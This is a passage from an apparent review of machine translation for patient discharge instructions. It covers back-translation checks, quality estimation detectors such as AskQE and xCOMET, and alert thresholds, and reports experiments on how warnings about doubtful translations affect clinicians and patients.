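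A model might undo its own mistakes when translating a text back into the original language, so the team also had other models do the return translation. The average score fell by only 0.0009. Translations by different models closely resembled each other, with a similarity score of 0.946. The team also checked whether Tagalog scored well because medical terms were left in English. The Tagalog translations kept 68% of these terms in English, but the team found no link between keeping English terms and the score across the two low-resource languages.

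Anyaegbuna and colleagues conclude that these models reliably preserve medical meaning in formal patient education material, regardless of how much data a language has. They suggest investigating whether rules based on measured performance might serve patients better than requiring human review when there are too few translators to provide it. The idea is plausible, since the high error rate that Brewster's team reported for ChatGPT in Haitian Creole in their 2024 study came from a much older model.

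But no human rated any of the translations. The team acknowledges that its scores may miss an invented dose or "take" in place of "do not take", which are the errors a hospital most needs to find. Agreement between models is less reassuring than it seems, because models trained on much of the same web text can make the same mistake.

The LaBSE scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of quality. The professional translations scored only 0.928 to 0.942 when the models translated them back into English, below the 0.987 for Claude's own translations. Claude may have translated better than the professionals, but a translation that follows the English closely will also score higher after back-translation than one that a professional has reworded for readers.

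The source texts were easier to translate than messages from a hospital ward. Professional writers had polished them, so they had no typos like the "low back stain" that misled Google Translate. They are also public, so a model could have been trained on them. To test for memorised text, the team shuffled the sentences of ten documents. They found no significant change in 10 of 12 combinations of model and language, although Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%.

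The team describes its p-value of 0.066 as "absence of a detected difference, not demonstrated equivalence". If the two groups were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. A small study can easily miss a real difference. To show that low-resource translations are good enough, the researchers would have needed a non-inferiority test like the Seattle team's.

When compared directly with the professional translations, translations into the low-resource languages did score lower, with a COMET average of 0.837 against 0.879 for the high-resource ones (p < 0.001). The translations may have been worse, but COMET may also be less accurate for Tagalog and Haitian Creole than for Spanish, as it was for several African languages, or the professionals may have phrased things differently. Bilingual raters could have settled the question by scoring a sample of the same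 documents. Anyaegbuna and colleagues say that their data cannot support relaxing human review of critical documents.

### The Harborview check

People can do the return translation instead of a model. In Jue (2026), translators at Harborview Medical Center translated machine output in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali back into English without seeing the original, and found nonsense and invented words.

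It is important to hide the original English from the translator checking the message, because someone who has just read "call us if the wound smells" may see that meaning in a garbled line. The patient will not have seen the English. A model translating the message back into English may also guess the meaning of a garbled word, which is one reason a good back-translation does not guarantee that the patient's version is good.

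Jue gives no counts, so the check can't provide an error rate. It also had no professional translation for comparison. The check works best as an inexpensive first step. If translators find invented words in the first few dozen phrases, the hospital can reject the product for that language without paying for a full test.

A translation can be wrong even if the person translating it back into English reports no problems. The "strict weight bearing" that Google Translate produced in Amharic or Tigrinya would go back into English as a sensible instruction, so the translator would have no reason to object. To catch the error, someone has to compare the translator's English with the original line by line.

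## Detecting a doubtful translation without a bilingual reader

An AI interpreter needs a reason to doubt a translation before it can respond to a possible error. A bilingual reader could find errors by comparing the two texts line by line, but a ward discharging a patient in the evening rarely has a bilingual reader. Software then has to compare the original with the output, without a correct translation to check against, because nobody has yet made one for a sheet the doctor has just typed.

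Nearly every method assumes the original text is correct. If speech recognition has turned "there is" into "there isn't", a faithful translation of the wrong sentence will look fine.

### Quality estimation models

Like COMET, a quality estimation model learns from rated translations to predict the score a human would give, but it uses only the original sentence and its translation. It outputs a single score, which for COMET-QE, the version of COMET built for this, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as average.

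A quality score for a whole sentence may hardly change when one wrong word reverses the meaning. Amrhein and Sennrich found this weakness in COMET, but later models improved. *xCOMET* (2023) describes a model that scores the sentence, marks the faulty words and grades each error as minor, major or critical. It caught most of the errors its developers planted, and a planted negation or number error typically lowered the sentence's score by around 20 points.

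Other tests had worse results. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on farm machinery manuals, cites one in which a strong quality estimation model missed antonyms and removed negations. It also cites a 2021 competition to find errors with consequences for health, safety, law or money. For English to German, the best system reached a correlation of 0.55 with human labels, where 1 is perfect. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) treats critical errors as a separate problem because scores of overall quality are poor at detecting changes to key facts.

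One problem is that a translation can score well because it reads well. In the 2025 competition that Lavie and colleagues ran, one scorer used only the translation. It matched human rankings of rival translations slightly better than CometKiwi, a widely used quality estimation model that uses both texts (0.494 against 0.484, where 1 is perfect). Without the original, a scorer cannot check whether a translation preserves the surgeon's instruction "non-weight bearing". Another test in the competition used translations that began faithfully and then drifted into fluent, irrelevant text. Popular models often gave them high scores, so they might also miss an error like the paragraph that ChatGPT invented in a urology handout.

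Detection also seems to get harder as translation improves. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well scores separated faulty translations from clean ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty translation gets a worse score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For English to German, CometKiwi's scores reached an AUC of 0.81 on output from the weakest of three translation systems but 0.72 on output from the strongest, GPT-4. Translation systems have improved a great deal since those 2023 outputs, and the errors that remain are probably the ones that look most like good translations.

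Google's 2025 successors build on a general language model. MetricX-25 predicts a score, and GemSpanEval lists each faulty phrase with its severity and type (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*). Locating errors is still hard. GemSpanEval had the best average in Lavie's competition, but it scored about 13% on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, while a second human rater scored about 47%. The marks also appear on the translated text, which the user may not be able to read. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), English speakers with little Spanish who were shown xCOMET's marks could see that a Spanish word was suspect but not what was wrong with it.

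In the most relevant medical test, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (*Fluent but not fail-safe*, October 2026) tried several detectors on German radiology reports that DeepL had translated into English. In one report, DeepL translated a German word for increased hardening of tissue as "multiple sclerosis", a real diagnosis that an English-speaking doctor would have no reason to question. Eight radiologists each rated the same 30 reports, and 18 of the reports received a rating of poor or unusable from at least one radiologist. No automatic method could reliably pick out those 18 (AUC 0.51 to 0.65).

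The detectors did poorly partly because the radiologists' own marks barely agreed (0.08, where 1 is perfect), and no detector can predict a label that changes with the rater. When Seibold and colleagues counted only the eight reports that at least two radiologists had marked down, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 reached 0.79 and 0.77 as judges, while COMET-QE remained weak. The two judges' scores are rough because there were so few such reports.

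The radiologists agreed much more about which words to correct. The team therefore trained a model on their corrections to 280 other reports and on planted errors in negation, numbers, and left versus right. The model predicted which short fragments a radiologist would change, with an AUC of 0.73 for fragments that at least six of the eight radiologists had corrected. Its predictions could save a bilingual checker time by showing where to look first.

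### Back-translation

Back-translation needs only a second run of a translation program. A person can then compare the two English texts, or a program can score their similarity with a metric such as BERTScore.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* that translating a message back into the original language combines the errors of both translations. Back-translation can also hide mistakes that the program undoes when translating back. One sentence in their test material recommended a week of "clonazepam bridge", meaning a short course of one drug to cover a gap in treatment. If the translation used the word for a bridge over a river, the back-translation would still read "bridge", and the doctor would not see why the patient was puzzled.

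Back-translation can also make a good translation look wrong. *Conmoción cerebral* is correct Spanish for concussion, but a program that translated it back word for word would give the doctor "cerebral commotion", and the doctor might hold back a sheet that was fine.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) argue in *AskQE* that a good return program is unlikely to hide errors and will at worst add some, so the check is more likely to raise false alarms than to miss mistakes. This is reasonable for garbled words but less convincing for the bridge, because a good program reverses a literal translation as faithfully as a poor one. Using a different program for the return translation avoids repeating one program's quirks in both directions, but it would still turn the word for a bridge into "bridge".

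Back-translation works for the ankle patient if the surgeon compares the returned "strict weight bearing" with the original "strict non-weight bearing". But the phrases differ by only three letters and a hyphen on a full page, so the surgeon or an automatic comparison might miss the difference.

### Asking both texts the same questions

AskQE replaces the overall comparison with specific questions. It works in five steps:

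1. A language model lists the separate facts in the original, and a classifier throws out any that contradict it.
2. A second language model writes questions that the original answers.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
4. The second model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.
5. A program measures how similar each pair of answers is and averages the results, so the score for *N* questions is the sum of the *N* similarities divided by *N*.

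Suppose the surgeon wrote "strict non-weight bearing on the left leg" and the program produced three questions. The answer to "Which leg does this concern?" is "left" in both the original and the back-translation, a similarity of 1. "How strict is the instruction?" also gets the same answer from both. The answer to "May the patient put weight on the leg?" is "no" in the original and "yes" in the back-translation, a similarity of 0, and anyone who saw those two answers would stop the sheet from going out.

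The average would be less alarming, at 0.67. On real biomedical translations, AskQE scores averaged 0.74 where the worst error was trivial and 0.69 where it was critical, so 0.67 would hardly stand out.

The result also depends on how the program words its questions. If the third one were "What kind of weight bearing is required?", the answers would be "strict non-weight bearing" and "strict weight bearing". They share two words out of three, which gives a similarity of 0.67 and an average of 0.89, higher than a typical sound translation scores. An AI interpreter that uses AskQE should therefore show someone the differing answers instead of relying on the average. It should also ask a yes-or-no question about every instruction to do or avoid something.

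Ki and colleagues simulated decisions to accept or reject translations from English into German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, and checked them against errors marked by professional translators. Decisions based on AskQE were correct 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for scoring the back-translation for similarity, 63.77% for xCOMET and 59.57% for an earlier version of MetricX.

AskQE's lead in accuracy is weak evidence of safety, though. A cruder rule, which set the limit at five mismatched answers, was right 74.19% of the time. The program wrote only 3.4 questions per passage on average, so this rule can seldom have rejected anything. Accepting nearly every translation would probably have scored about as well as AskQE, and accuracy does not measure how many dangerous translations each method stopped.

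AskQE also had difficulty with changes of intensity. If the translation had kept the "non-" but dropped "strict", AskQE might have missed the error. That is a smaller error than a reversal, but a patient who reads "avoid putting weight on your leg" may decide that a few steps to the bathroom are all right.

### Comparing several translations

Another method is to translate the message several times and look for disagreement. The system can run the same model repeatedly with some randomness, or send the sentence to different models. If seven of ten Tigrinya versions tell the patient to keep weight off the leg and three tell her to put weight on it, the system has a reason to stop. Comparing the versions requires a language model or back-translation, so this method shares their weaknesses.

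Some evidence suggests that comparing a translation with others of the same passage helps in judging its quality. One entry in the 2025 competition scored each translation alongside two others, and it matched human rankings slightly better than CometKiwi, which scored each translation alone (0.506 against 0.484). The two scorers also differed in their training, which may explain some of the gain.

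Comparing several translations of the same message works best for catching mistakes that a model makes only some of the time. A model that has learned the wrong word will repeat it in every version, and other models may share the mistake. Harmless differences in wording can also cause false alarms, since "keep weight off" and "do not stand on" are equally good. The comparison therefore has to be based on whether the versions would lead the patient to do different things.

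### Fixed checks

A program can catch some errors without a model of translation quality by listing every number and unit in the original and checking that each one appears in the translation. *INVAR-Agri* reports that rules of this kind find number and unit errors with high precision. They run instantly, and a nurse can understand the result ("the original has 500 mg and the translation has 50 mg").

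The program needs to treat "twice" and "2 times" as the same, and to handle the many languages that write 2.5 as 2,5 and the some that use other digits. Even then, it checks only that the numbers are present. A sheet that listed one drug's dose under another drug would pass unless the program also matched each number to its drug.

A drug-name check needs a list of each medicine's accepted names in the patient's language. The check would have caught the mistranslations of ibuprofen as "anti-tank missile" and Coumadin as "soybean". For a low-resource language, a pharmacist and a translator may have to write the list, but only once.

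Negation is the hardest to check with rules. Discharge English often forbids things without the word "not", as in "hold", "avoid" or "stop". In Amharic and Tigrinya, negation usually attaches to the verb, so a program can't search for one separate word. Comparing the English original with the English back-translation is easier. For the ankle patient, the program would find "non-" in the original and no negation in the back-translation. This check still depends on the back-translation, but it specifically flags a difference that a tired reader could overlook.

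### A model's own doubt

Designers can also ask a language model how likely its translation is to be wrong, or use the probability it gave each word as it wrote. One entry in the 2025 competition scored translations by these probabilities. It agreed with human rankings of individual passages less well (0.464) than the scorer that never saw the original. A probability largely measures how expected the words are, so a wrong translation could still score well if it used an ordinary hospital phrase such as "strict weight bearing".

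The same entry was better at recognising complete failures in Serbian, many of which were in the wrong script. It scored 69%, against 49% for MetricX-25 and 86% for a second human. Low confidence may therefore help to catch a badly wrong translation, even if it does not reveal a missing "not".

Using a separate model to judge a translation avoids having the translator mark its own work. Lavie and colleagues found that such judges were much better at comparing translation systems than at assessing single translations. GPT-4.1 shared first place at picking the better system overall but ranked 18th on individual passages, and Claude 4 fell from second to 31st. These models could therefore help a hospital choose a product, but they are less suited to deciding whether to hand over a particular translated sheet. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Even so, a judge's "90% sure" rating means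 little until someone has checked how often its judgements with that rating are correct.

### Where to set the threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold at which the system flags a translation. A stricter threshold catches more harmful errors but also flags more good translations.

Researchers took 28 sentences from six emergency discharge instructions and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. They chose sentences that were complex or contained words with several meanings, so errors were more common than in ordinary discharge instructions. Three bilingual physicians agreed on the clinical risk of each translation and rated nine as moderate risk or worse. The researchers also scored each translation with COMET-QE and converted the scores into three labels: consistent with the original, keeps most of the meaning, or keeps only some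 of it.

| Rule | Sentences flagged | Harmful ones caught, of 9 | Others flagged, of 19 | Harmful among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the lowest label | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 of 24 |
| Flag the two lowest labels | 14 | 7 | 7 | 2 of 14 |
| Flag everything | 28 | 9 | 19 | none passed |

Flagging only the lowest label would have caught the one life-threatening translation, which concerned epilepsy medicines, but missed both translations rated highly significant, including an instruction to start two antibiotics. Flagging the middle label as well would have added ten checks and caught five more harmful sentences. Flagging everything would have added another 14 checks to catch the last two, which the physicians rated as moderate risks. For discharge instructions, hospitals should probably flag at least the lowest and middle labels.

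The cut-offs are fragile. Mehandru and colleagues set them using 125 sentences from simulated consultations, rated by a single bilingual physician. The middle label covers only scores from 0.072 to 0.101 on a scale from −1 to 1, yet ten of the 28 sentences fell inside it. A new version of the model, or a ward with a different writing style, could change the labels of many sentences. Catching seven of only nine harmful sentences is compatible with a true catch rate from 40% to 97%.

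### The same detector in two languages

The share of passed messages that are harmful depends on the translation system as well as the detector. Suppose a detector always catches 7 in 9 harmful messages and wrongly flags 7 in 19 of the others, as the middle rule did. At Seattle Children's Hospital, Martos and colleagues found errors that could affect care in 7% of machine-translated Spanish sections and 92% of Somali ones. For 1,000 messages at each rate, the detector would do this:

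| | 7% harmful | 92% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 54 | 716 |
| Harmful and passed | 16 | 204 |
| Not harmful but flagged | 343 | 29 |
| Not harmful and passed | 587 | 51 |
| Share of passed messages that are harmful | 3% | 80% |

These figures are only an illustration, not a forecast for Spanish or Somali. They combine a detector's performance on Chinese sentences with error rates for sections several times as long in those two languages. The translations also came from different programs, and the two studies defined harm differently.

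At a 92% error rate, four out of five messages that the system delivered as safe would be harmful, even though the detector was no worse than before. To cut that share to 3% with the same false alarm rate, the detector could miss no more than about 1 in 590 harmful messages. Adding a second, equally good detector that made its mistakes independently would still leave 59% of the passed messages harmful. Checking individual messages can't make a system safe in a language it translates this badly, so the hospital should test the system to identify such languages and block them.

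In the easier case, the problem is false alarms. The detector flags about 400 of the 1,000 messages, but only 54 of those are harmful. If a sheet has four or five sections and the flags fall independently, nearly nine sheets in ten would carry at least one flag. A hospital that sent every flagged sheet to a translator would save little by using the software, so it would need a better detector or a way to check only the flagged sections.

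### Detection in low-resource languages

The calculation was optimistic for Somali, because detectors tend to be weaker in languages with little data, as do the automatic scores that researchers use to test translation systems. Lavie and colleagues report that the newer entries in their competition did little better on African languages. For translations from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, the correlation between the entries' scores and human ratings fell to around 0.1, which is too low to be of much use in judging a single message.

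A trained score also tends to vary with the target language, so it is likely to be lower for translations into a low-resource language, whatever their quality. A single cut-off for all languages could flag nearly every Tigrinya message and very few Spanish ones. A hospital would have to set a separate cut-off for each language using bilingual ratings, which are scarcest for the languages where the hospital most needs them.

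Translations that are entirely wrong are somewhat easier to catch. In Maasai, human raters frequently marked a whole passage as wrong, often because the system had made it up. GemSpanEval had its best result in Maasai, at 35%, but a second human reached 93%. Simpler safeguards, such as a program that identifies the language and script of the output, could catch some of the failures that scores miss.

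Back-translation is particularly weak here because the program translating back into English may handle the language no better than the first program did. It may turn a sound translation into garbled English, or a broken sentence into plausible English. AskQE relies on back-translation, so it has both problems. It included Hindi and Tagalog in a test with planted errors, but its test on naturally occurring errors covered only widely used languages.

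Developers have begun to work around the shortage of ratings. *Domain-Specific Quality Estimation for Machine Translation in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2026), which studies specialised text translated between English and Indian languages, uses signals from the middle layers of a language model because these may capture shared meaning across languages better than the final layer does. Another method is to plant errors in good translations. According to *INVAR-Agri*, quality labels made automatically from paired translations work about as well as human ones. A hospital with a few hundred professionally translated sheets in Somali could delete negations, swap left and right and change doses, then use the altered copies to train or test a detector. It would still need real errors to judge how well the detector works, because a system that is bad at Somali makes many mistakes that nobody would think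 to plant.

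## Warning the clinician and the patient

When a detector marks a translation as doubtful on a ward, a clinician who can't read it usually has to decide whether to give it to the patient. A warning is useful if it leads the clinician to hold back bad translations and still hand over good ones. Mehandru and colleagues tested two kinds of help in a randomised experiment with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese.

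### The experiment with 65 physicians

The physicians reviewed the 28 discharge sentences that Google Translate had translated into Chinese. For each one, they read the full English instruction, then the sentence and its translation, and decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They also rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5.

The 65 physicians first decided whether to hand over each of the 28 translated sentences with no help, then decided again with one of two aids. Thirty of them, chosen at random, saw one of three quality labels based on COMET-QE scores. The other 35 saw a back-translation, also from Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the translations adequate, so the right answer was to hand over those 15 and hold back the other 13.

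Mehandru and colleagues scored the physicians by confidence-weighted accuracy. A right decision adds the physician's confidence divided by five, and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. The score is the average over the 28 sentences, scaled here to 100. A physician who is completely sure gains 100 points for a right decision and loses 100 for a wrong one, while one who admits to guessing loses only 20 for a wrong one.

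With the labels, the physicians' average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 (p = 0.03). With back-translation it rose from 7.9 to 8.6, which is no real change. All of these scores are low. A physician who approved every translation with full confidence would have scored 7, and physicians without help did little better than that.

On the dangerous sentences the ranking of the two aids reversed. The table gives the share of physicians who correctly held back some of the bad translations:

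| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | With back-translation | With label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Starting two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Fainting (vasovagal response) | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Not driving or drinking on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
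| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Both results hold because the overall score counts every sentence equally, and more than half of the translations were fine. Labels helped physicians hand over the good translations. Back-translation helped them stop the bad ones but not hand over the good ones, probably because a sound Chinese sentence can be translated back into odd English. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the overall score.

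The wording of the labels also did harm. Both high-risk translations carried the middle label, which described them as retaining most of the meaning. That sounds good enough to hand over, and about half of the physicians would have handed over the antibiotic instruction. The epilepsy sentence had the lowest label, which described it as missing significant parts, and four in five physicians would have held it back. Back-translation also had a weakness, as most physicians in both groups would have given out the faulty line about ibuprofen and aspirin.

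Afterwards, physicians rated their confidence in using the label system at work at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for Google Translate with back-translations. A hospital that chose between the two by surveying staff would therefore have picked the label system, which let more dangerous errors through.

The setting was artificial. The physicians had to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more willing to share the translations. The researchers also picked difficult sentences. Ordinary instruction sheets have fewer errors, so needlessly withholding good translations would count more heavily against back-translation there.

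### Later experiments

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki and colleagues compared four aids in a study of 72 English speakers who had little or no Spanish. The participants read 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to give to a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual check first. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe to share and ten unsafe, and most of the unsafe ones contained a planted error that changed the meaning.

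Without help, participants correctly judged 73% of the good translations and 51% of the bad ones, so on the bad ones they did about as well as guessing. Each participant then judged the same sentences again with one aid. One group saw suspect Spanish words marked by severity, another read a short assessment by a language model, a third saw a back-translation, and the fourth saw a table of AskQE's questions and paired answers, with matching and differing answers in different colours.

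| Aid | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | Bad translations held back | Good translations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 75.3% |
| Written assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 80.5% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 84.8% |

Every aid except the marked words brought a statistically significant gain. The question table did best, although its lead over back-translation could be due to chance. The written assessment mostly made people more suspicious. They caught more bad translations but doubted more good ones, and in 13% of cases they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 8% for the question table.

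Participants trusted the question table, the best aid, most and found it the least mentally demanding, though they rated the assessment and the back-translation just as helpful. Even with the table, they passed 31% of the bad translations. If these figures held on a ward, a warning screen alone would not make it safe to give out unchecked sheets.

Back-translation worked better here than it had for the physicians, most likely because Ki and colleagues inserted errors into professional translations. The rest of the sentence came back as clean English, so the error stood out. The physicians read Google's Chinese translated back into English by Google, which had more distracting flaws.

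Marks work better on words the reader understands. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 45 people read English translations of spoken French, much as a doctor would read what a patient has said. For each of 16 passages, participants could send doubtful sentences to a professional for retranslation. A computer program then answered a question using the resulting translation. Participants earned up to 12 points for a right answer, with a deduction for each sentence they had sent, and lost 6 points for a wrong one.

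The program answered correctly 70% of the time when errors were marked, 68% when participants saw a French transcript, and 65% with no aid. But the group with marks had the lowest score, 38.5 points against 49.8 with the transcript and 46.9 with no aid, because people sent off almost anything that was marked. In a hospital, that would mean paying a translator to check sentences that were fine.

The transcript's advantage came entirely from people with intermediate French. Those with basic French did slightly worse with it, although the groups had only four or five people. The marks were also better than a clinic could expect, because the software that made them had the correct English to compare against.

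### Choosing what to show, when and to whom

A warning can score the whole message or mark a phrase. The physicians in Mehandru's study wanted a yes or no on whether the translation was correct, then an explanation of where the error was and what type it was, in medical terms. A score for the whole message gives them none of that. The clinician needs the mark on the English text, and the patient needs it on the translation. For a bilingual checker, the software can mark both. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) reports that bilingual readers found more negation errors in English translations of Portuguese when the software marked the phrases that differed in meaning.

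The warning should also state the possible consequence, as in "This may tell the patient to walk on the leg." If it reads only "Possible meaning error, severity major," the nurse has to work out what could happen. To write the more specific warning, the system needs the back-translation or the two conflicting answers from a question table, because a score alone doesn't show what went wrong.

A warning is easiest to act on before the patient has the message. With a printed sheet, the system can hold back one line and print the rest. In live speech, it has to either delay the sentence for a few seconds or play it and then interrupt, by which time the patient may have answered.

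Some evidence of a mistranslation appears only after the message is delivered, though. In *Ouvia*, 174 English-speaking senders rated Portuguese translations of their own messages, which they couldn't read. They rated the translations again after learning how a bilingual checker had scored them and which questions about the message a Portuguese speaker had answered correctly. Average ratings fell by 0.19 to 0.40 on a five-point scale in all three groups of speakers, and the ratings became more spread out. The senders had at first been too trusting, and evidence of what the listener understood helped them distinguish between translations. On a ward, a patient's wrong answer when asked to repeat an instruction can give the clinician similar evidence, provided the answer is translated correctly.

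The interpreter should warn the person who wrote the message. For a discharge sheet, that is the clinician, who knows what the line was supposed to say and can change it. The patient may notice nonsense such as "changes in poetry", but she can't tell when a sensible instruction is wrong. When the patient speaks, it is the doctor who can't check a fluent translation against the original. Messages from patient to doctor may need warnings more. *Language Barriers in the Delivery of Musculoskeletal Care and Future Directions* cites a review of nine studies from 2019 to 2024 in which accuracy was 83% to 97.8% from English and 36% to 76% into English.

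### A bad warning and a good one

Take the surgeon's line "strict non-weight bearing", which the software has turned into Tigrinya for "strict weight bearing". A bad warning to the nurse would read:

> Translation quality: 71%. Automatic translations may contain errors. Please verify before use.

A warning that gives only an overall confidence score, such as 71%, would look much the same on every translated sheet. The nurse can't tell from it which line is doubtful or what 71% means for a broken ankle, and can't check the Tigrinya, so the only reliable result is a record that someone warned the nurse.

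A better one would hold the line and read:

> Do not give out this line yet. You wrote: "strict non-weight bearing, left leg". The Tigrinya may mean that the patient should PUT weight on the leg, which could shift the bone. Call a Tigrinya interpreter, or write the line another way.

The word "may" is there because the error could be in the back-translation. The nurse doesn't need to find out whether it is, since both choices offered are safe.

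The patient's version is harder to write. "This translation may be inaccurate" leaves her standing at the top of the stairs with no instruction at all. She needs to know which line is in doubt, what to do in the meantime and whom to ask:

> The line about your left leg may be wrong. Keep all weight off that leg until a nurse has gone over that line with you and an interpreter. Ask to do this before you leave.

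A professional has to translate the patient's warning in advance, because a warning from the same doubtful software could also be wrong. Once the hospital has a reliable Tigrinya translation of "keep all weight off that leg", it should print that sentence in place of the doubtful one. A warning to the patient is therefore mainly for lines that no stock sentence covers, and for those the hospital may have no safe interim advice. For example, telling a patient to stop a medicine until someone has checked the translation could cause a seizure if the medicine is for epilepsy. In such cases the clinician has to resolve the doubtful line before the patient goes home.

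### Too many warnings

Clinicians who see a warning on every sheet will learn to click past it. In the earlier illustration, where 7% of sections were harmful, only 54 of the detector's 397 flags were right, so about six warnings in seven would be false. People may also overreact to warnings, as Han's participants did, and send everything to a translator.

The usual suggestion, to warn less often and only where an error could injure someone, would make more of the warnings correct but could miss some harmful errors. Suppose that all the harmful errors fell in the third of sections that deal with medicines, limits on activity and reasons to come back, and that the system warned only about those. The same detector would raise about 150 warnings and still catch the 54 harmful sections, so more than one warning in three would be right. In practice, harmful errors won't all fall in those sections.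 A list of dangerous topics might not cover the sentence that changed a disease's "progressing" to "improving", for example.

A nurse can dismiss a false alarm in seconds if the warning shows the two English versions side by side, but a percentage gives no reason to dismiss the warning or act on it. Hospitals can count how often staff override each type of warning and how often they were right to, then drop the types that are nearly always wrong. These measures don't help in a language where most sections are faulty, and the hospital should block that language instead.

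### False reassurance

When a system warns about some mistranslations, users can assume that messages without a warning are correct. Li, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Warning Erroneous Chat Translations in Cross-lingual Communication*, collected 1,860 responses from English, Chinese and Japanese speakers to a simulated chat with a foreign partner. Participants went through the same chat with and without warnings about mistranslations. About 70% found the warnings helpful, but 103 said they had changed their replies because they were now sure there were no mistranslations, having taken the absence of a warning as a guarantee.

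The guarantee held in that experiment because the researchers had planted the errors and every warning was correct. A hospital's detector will miss some errors. In Mehandru's study, 4 of the 14 translations with the top label were inadequate. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that translated discharge instructions with serious faults often passed automatic scoring. One of its researchers gives the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food".

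Ki and colleagues' software displayed "AI did not detect any errors" when it had nothing to mark. A hospital's system should not do that. It could report only what it has checked, for instance that all the doses match but that it has not checked the meaning. It could also show the back-translation of every line about medicines or activity, so that the clinician has to look at the most dangerous lines whether or not they are flagged. That takes time on every sheet, and back-translation can also create false confidence. In an earlier experiment that Mehandru and colleagues cite, it made people much more confident when booking a hotel room in a language they didn't speak, but the translations were no better.

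*Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) distinguishes how much people trust a system from whether its behaviour warrants that trust. A satisfaction survey measures only how much people trust it. To measure whether that trust is warranted, a hospital can plant known errors in test sheets and record how many its staff catch.

### The frightened patient

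A warning may scare a patient away from a sheet that is mostly right, or leave her to judge a translation she has no means of judging. Xiao and colleagues saw a mild version of the second problem in their museum. Visitors whose translation had sent them to the wrong picture were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish, but without good Spanish, this didn't help them. A patient who is told to be careful with a translation has to make the same kind of comparison.

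Clinicians who doubt a translation can reasonably try to resolve the doubt before telling the patient if she is still on the ward and an interpreter is twenty minutes away. Waiting is much less defensible if she goes home with the doubtful line, because the hospital then knows about a risk to her that she doesn't. Human interpreters have to disclose their own uncertainty for this reason. A patient who knows that one line is in doubt can at least ask a bilingual relative about it.

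In Li and colleagues' study, more than 60% of participants in each language found warnings helpful, whether the error was in a message they had sent or one they had received. The warnings also cleared up odd phrases that English and Chinese speakers had taken for jokes or slang, and that Japanese speakers had put down to the omissions normal in Japanese conversation. Only 54% of the Japanese speakers had noticed any mistranslation unaided, compared with about 75% of the others. But nobody's health depended on the chat, and few studies have tested whether patients find such warnings helpful or alarming. In a research agenda for AI language services, Lynch, Witt and Fernandez list patients' perceptions, trust and comprehension among the understudied questions.

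### What patients say they want

Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026) describes the most relevant recent study, led by the physician Gezzer Ortega. In it, 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients watched simulated post-operative visits, some with an AI interpreter and some with a human interpreter on video, and then gave interviews. The AI interpreter was No Barrier, a commercial product, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

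The patients valued the AI for its speed, convenience and privacy, and for letting them speak directly to the clinician, especially in routine or urgent exchanges with little emotion. For complex, sensitive or high-stakes conversations, they preferred a human interpreter, who they felt brought empathy and cultural understanding. They doubted that the AI could handle dialects and emotional nuance, but they also worried about technical delays and accuracy with the video interpreters. Trust, autonomy and a sense of control drove their choices.

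Ortega's team compared kinds of interpreter, not kinds of warning, and 23 Spanish speakers at one American health system can't represent patients who speak Somali or Tigrinya. Still, for patients who care about control, a warning that offers a choice is more useful than one that only reports a problem, because it lets them decide what happens next.

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for such evidence. In the review of nine studies cited above, 84% to 96.6% of patients were satisfied with AI translation, compared with 53.8% to 86.7% of clinicians, who worried about quality and misunderstandings. A patient who receives a fluent but wrong instruction has no reason to be dissatisfied until she acts on it. There is even less evidence on written messages. *Digital Health Technology Use Among Spanish Speakers in the US*, a 2025 review, found no studies of how aware patients were of AI tools built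 into patient portals or how comfortable they were with them.

For *Designing Beyond Language* (2025), researchers interviewed 14 patient navigators, who help patients find their way through the health system, about AI for Spanish speakers with limited English. The navigators said that low literacy, unreliable access to technology and having to disclose sensitive information could undermine trust. A printed warning does little for a patient who struggles to read, so a nurse should be able to play the warning aloud.

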